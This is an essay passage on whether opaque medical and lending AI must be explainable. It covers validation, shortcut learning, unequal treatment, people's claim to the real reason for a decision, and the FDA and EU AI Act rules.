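Blackman and Veerapen argue that doctors already rely on something similar to opaque AI. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines are based on expert opinion without direct evidence, which they say makes guidelines "black boxes in their own right". Doctors weigh a guideline's advice against everything else they know about the patient, and Blackman and Veerapen think doctors can treat a model's output the same way. They conclude that the arguments so far don't show that medical AI must be explainable if a clinician makes the decision, but they find the case against opaque systems compelling when the systems decide on their own.

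The comparison is a good guide to how much authority to give a model. A doctor can disagree with either kind of advice, and neither requires a complete theory of why it works.

The comparison with guidelines works less well for shortcuts, because a guideline states which facts change its advice. NICE's pneumonia guidance may rest partly on opinion, but anyone can read that a penicillin allergy changes the drug and that private insurance doesn't. If NICE had written a different rule for patients who need an interpreter, every reader could have seen it and objected. A model can apply such a rule without anyone having written it or being able to read it. Doctors may not know whether advice from either source is right, but with a model they may also not know what the advice depends on.

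### The same rule will meet new patients

A model that recommends the right drug because of a patient's postcode will use the postcode again for the next patient, and may then recommend the wrong drug. Validation can in principle address this concern about future mistakes. The test set has to include enough cases where the postcode and the clinical evidence favour different drugs, and its patients have to resemble those on whom doctors will use the system.

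Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, created a simulation that shows why the second requirement matters. They trained a model to detect kidney disease in hospital patients, using 20,000 invented records, and tested it on 100,000 more. The model did well, with an AUC of 0.80, but it had learned that older people had a lower risk of kidney disease, when in the simulation their risk was higher.

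This happened because the data included only people in hospital. In a made-up example, suppose kidney disease affects 20 of 1,000 younger people and 50 of 1,000 older people, and all 70 are in hospital. Another 10 younger people and 190 older people are there for other reasons. Among hospital patients, 20 of the 30 younger people (67%) have kidney disease, compared with 50 of the 240 older people (21%).

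The pattern is real in that hospital, and Carriero and colleagues suggest that it could be worth keeping in a model meant for similar hospitals. In a family doctor's practice, it would make the model underestimate older patients' risk. Testing the model on the practice's patients could reveal this, but testing it on another 100,000 hospital patients wouldn't. The researchers also used an explanation method, which showed that the model associated older age with lower risk, but a reviewer would still have to know where the data came from to judge whether that was a problem.

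A defender of validation would therefore limit each system to the settings and decisions it was tested on. This is sensible, but hospitals would have to keep testing as they buy new scanners and change how they treat patients. The tests could also miss rare failures. If a shortcut causes an error in one patient in 1,000, a test on 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of containing no such error.

Some defenders of the validation view ask for more than good test results. Buijsman describes an account by Durán and Jongsma in which experts must also have reason to think a system's output is a reliable guide to the decision. Software that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail, however well it scored, because experts have no reason to think the shape of a face reveals criminality. An X-ray classifier that relied on the scanner should fail too, but only if someone knew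 about that reliance.

### Unequal treatment within the rules

Patients can have grounds for complaint even when every prescription passes an ordinary accuracy test, as in the earlier example of antibiotics chosen based on their insurance.

Validation can address part of this complaint if it includes comparing how the system treats different people. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that developers can find and reduce discrimination by looking at how outcomes are distributed, without explaining the model. The breakdowns and paired tests described earlier work this way, but someone has to choose the right comparison. The cost-prediction software was about equally accurate for Black and White patients, and its bias appeared only when researchers compared the patients' health.

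It is harder to say whether unequal treatment is wrong when it leaves nobody worse off. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and a model recommends one for patients of one religion and the other for everyone else. Someone who cares only about health outcomes could say that no patient has lost anything. Many people would still object to choosing by religion, though they wouldn't mind if the hospital had tossed a coin, with the same medical results. A paired test could show that the model uses religion, but people still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

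The complaint is much stronger when the system allocates something scarce. Blackman and Veerapen quote Jon Rueda and colleagues, who argue that a fair process for allocating medical resources needs public reasons and a way to challenge the decision. Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients can still have both if a human allocates the resources with the model's help.

That reply depends on how much the human decides. If the pharmacist in the earlier example simply reviews the first 20 patients on the AI system's list, the AI system has decided which patients get reviewed, and the pharmacist can't tell the 21st patient why someone else came first.

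### Being owed the real reason

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and says that their debts are too high for their income, but the AI model it used had relied on their neighbourhood. The applicant pays off some of the debt, applies again and is refused again. The stated reason might have been a good one for refusing the loan, but it misled the applicant about what to change and hid the reason they could have challenged.

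Buijsman summarises Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people need explanations to work out how to reach their goals under a system's rules, and to hold others to account for mistakes and unfairness. An explanation that gives a false reason doesn't help people do either.

Validation can't resolve this complaint, because an error rate measures how often the bank makes mistakes and doesn't explain why it refused this loan. A paired test on the applicant's own case would be more useful, since it could show that a different neighbourhood would have changed the decision. But the bank would have to think of testing the neighbourhood and be willing to disclose the result.

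One reply is that people often give false reasons too. A recruiter who dislikes an applicant's accent might sincerely say that the applicant lacked experience. Buijsman attributes to London the argument that AI shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than people do. This is a fair reason not to demand perfect explanations from a model, but the applicant could still fairly complain about the recruiter, or about a model that did the same thing.

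Buijsman proposes using opaque systems in ways that leave people able to explain the decisions that matter. In one example, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims with high enough scores. Employees assess all the others without AI help, so they can give their own reasons for any rejection. In another, a radiologist and an AI system screen mammograms independently, and a woman has further tests if either finds something suspicious.

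These arrangements solve much of the problem but don't remove every effect of a shortcut. If the insurer's system relied on postcodes, people in some areas would get their money immediately, while others with identical claims would wait for an employee to examine them. The employee could honestly explain each rejection without knowing why the system had referred the claim to them.

How much someone is owed the real reason probably depends on the decision, as Robbins suggests. A patient who gets a suitable antibiotic mainly needs a good medical reason to take it, and the guideline provides one. Someone denied a transplant has a much stronger claim to know what counted against them.

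### What US and EU law require

The US exemption described earlier, for decision-support software that lets professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. An X-ray classifier still counts as a medical device, and its developer usually has to give the FDA evidence of how well it performs.

US law therefore relies mainly on the doctor's review for exempt software and on validation for many other products, and either could miss a shortcut. The description of inputs that the FDA recommends might make a doctor suspicious by revealing that a prescribing tool receives patients' insurance details, but it wouldn't show whether those details had changed a particular recommendation. Validation results would look good if they came from hospitals where the shortcut works.

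The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, and AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, interpret their outputs and override them. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the outputs, but doesn't specify how fully a system must explain each output.

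As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to hiring and credit systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A hospital or employer should check the current version of the Act before relying on either set of dates.

Human oversight would rarely expose a shortcut behind an acceptable output, because the overseer sees the same output as any other reviewer. Article 10 may be more useful, because it requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to illegal discrimination. A careful developer might notice that all the COVID-19 X-rays in a training set came from one source and the rest from another. The link between asthma and survival would be easier to miss, because it doesn't look like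 a fault in the data.

EU law also gives the people affected some rights to an explanation. Article 86 of the Act lets someone seriously affected by certain high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and lending, ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about automated credit scoring that data protection law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

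That ruling comes close to requiring the real reason. But a bank that has never tested whether neighbourhood affects its model's decisions could honestly leave neighbourhood out of its explanation.
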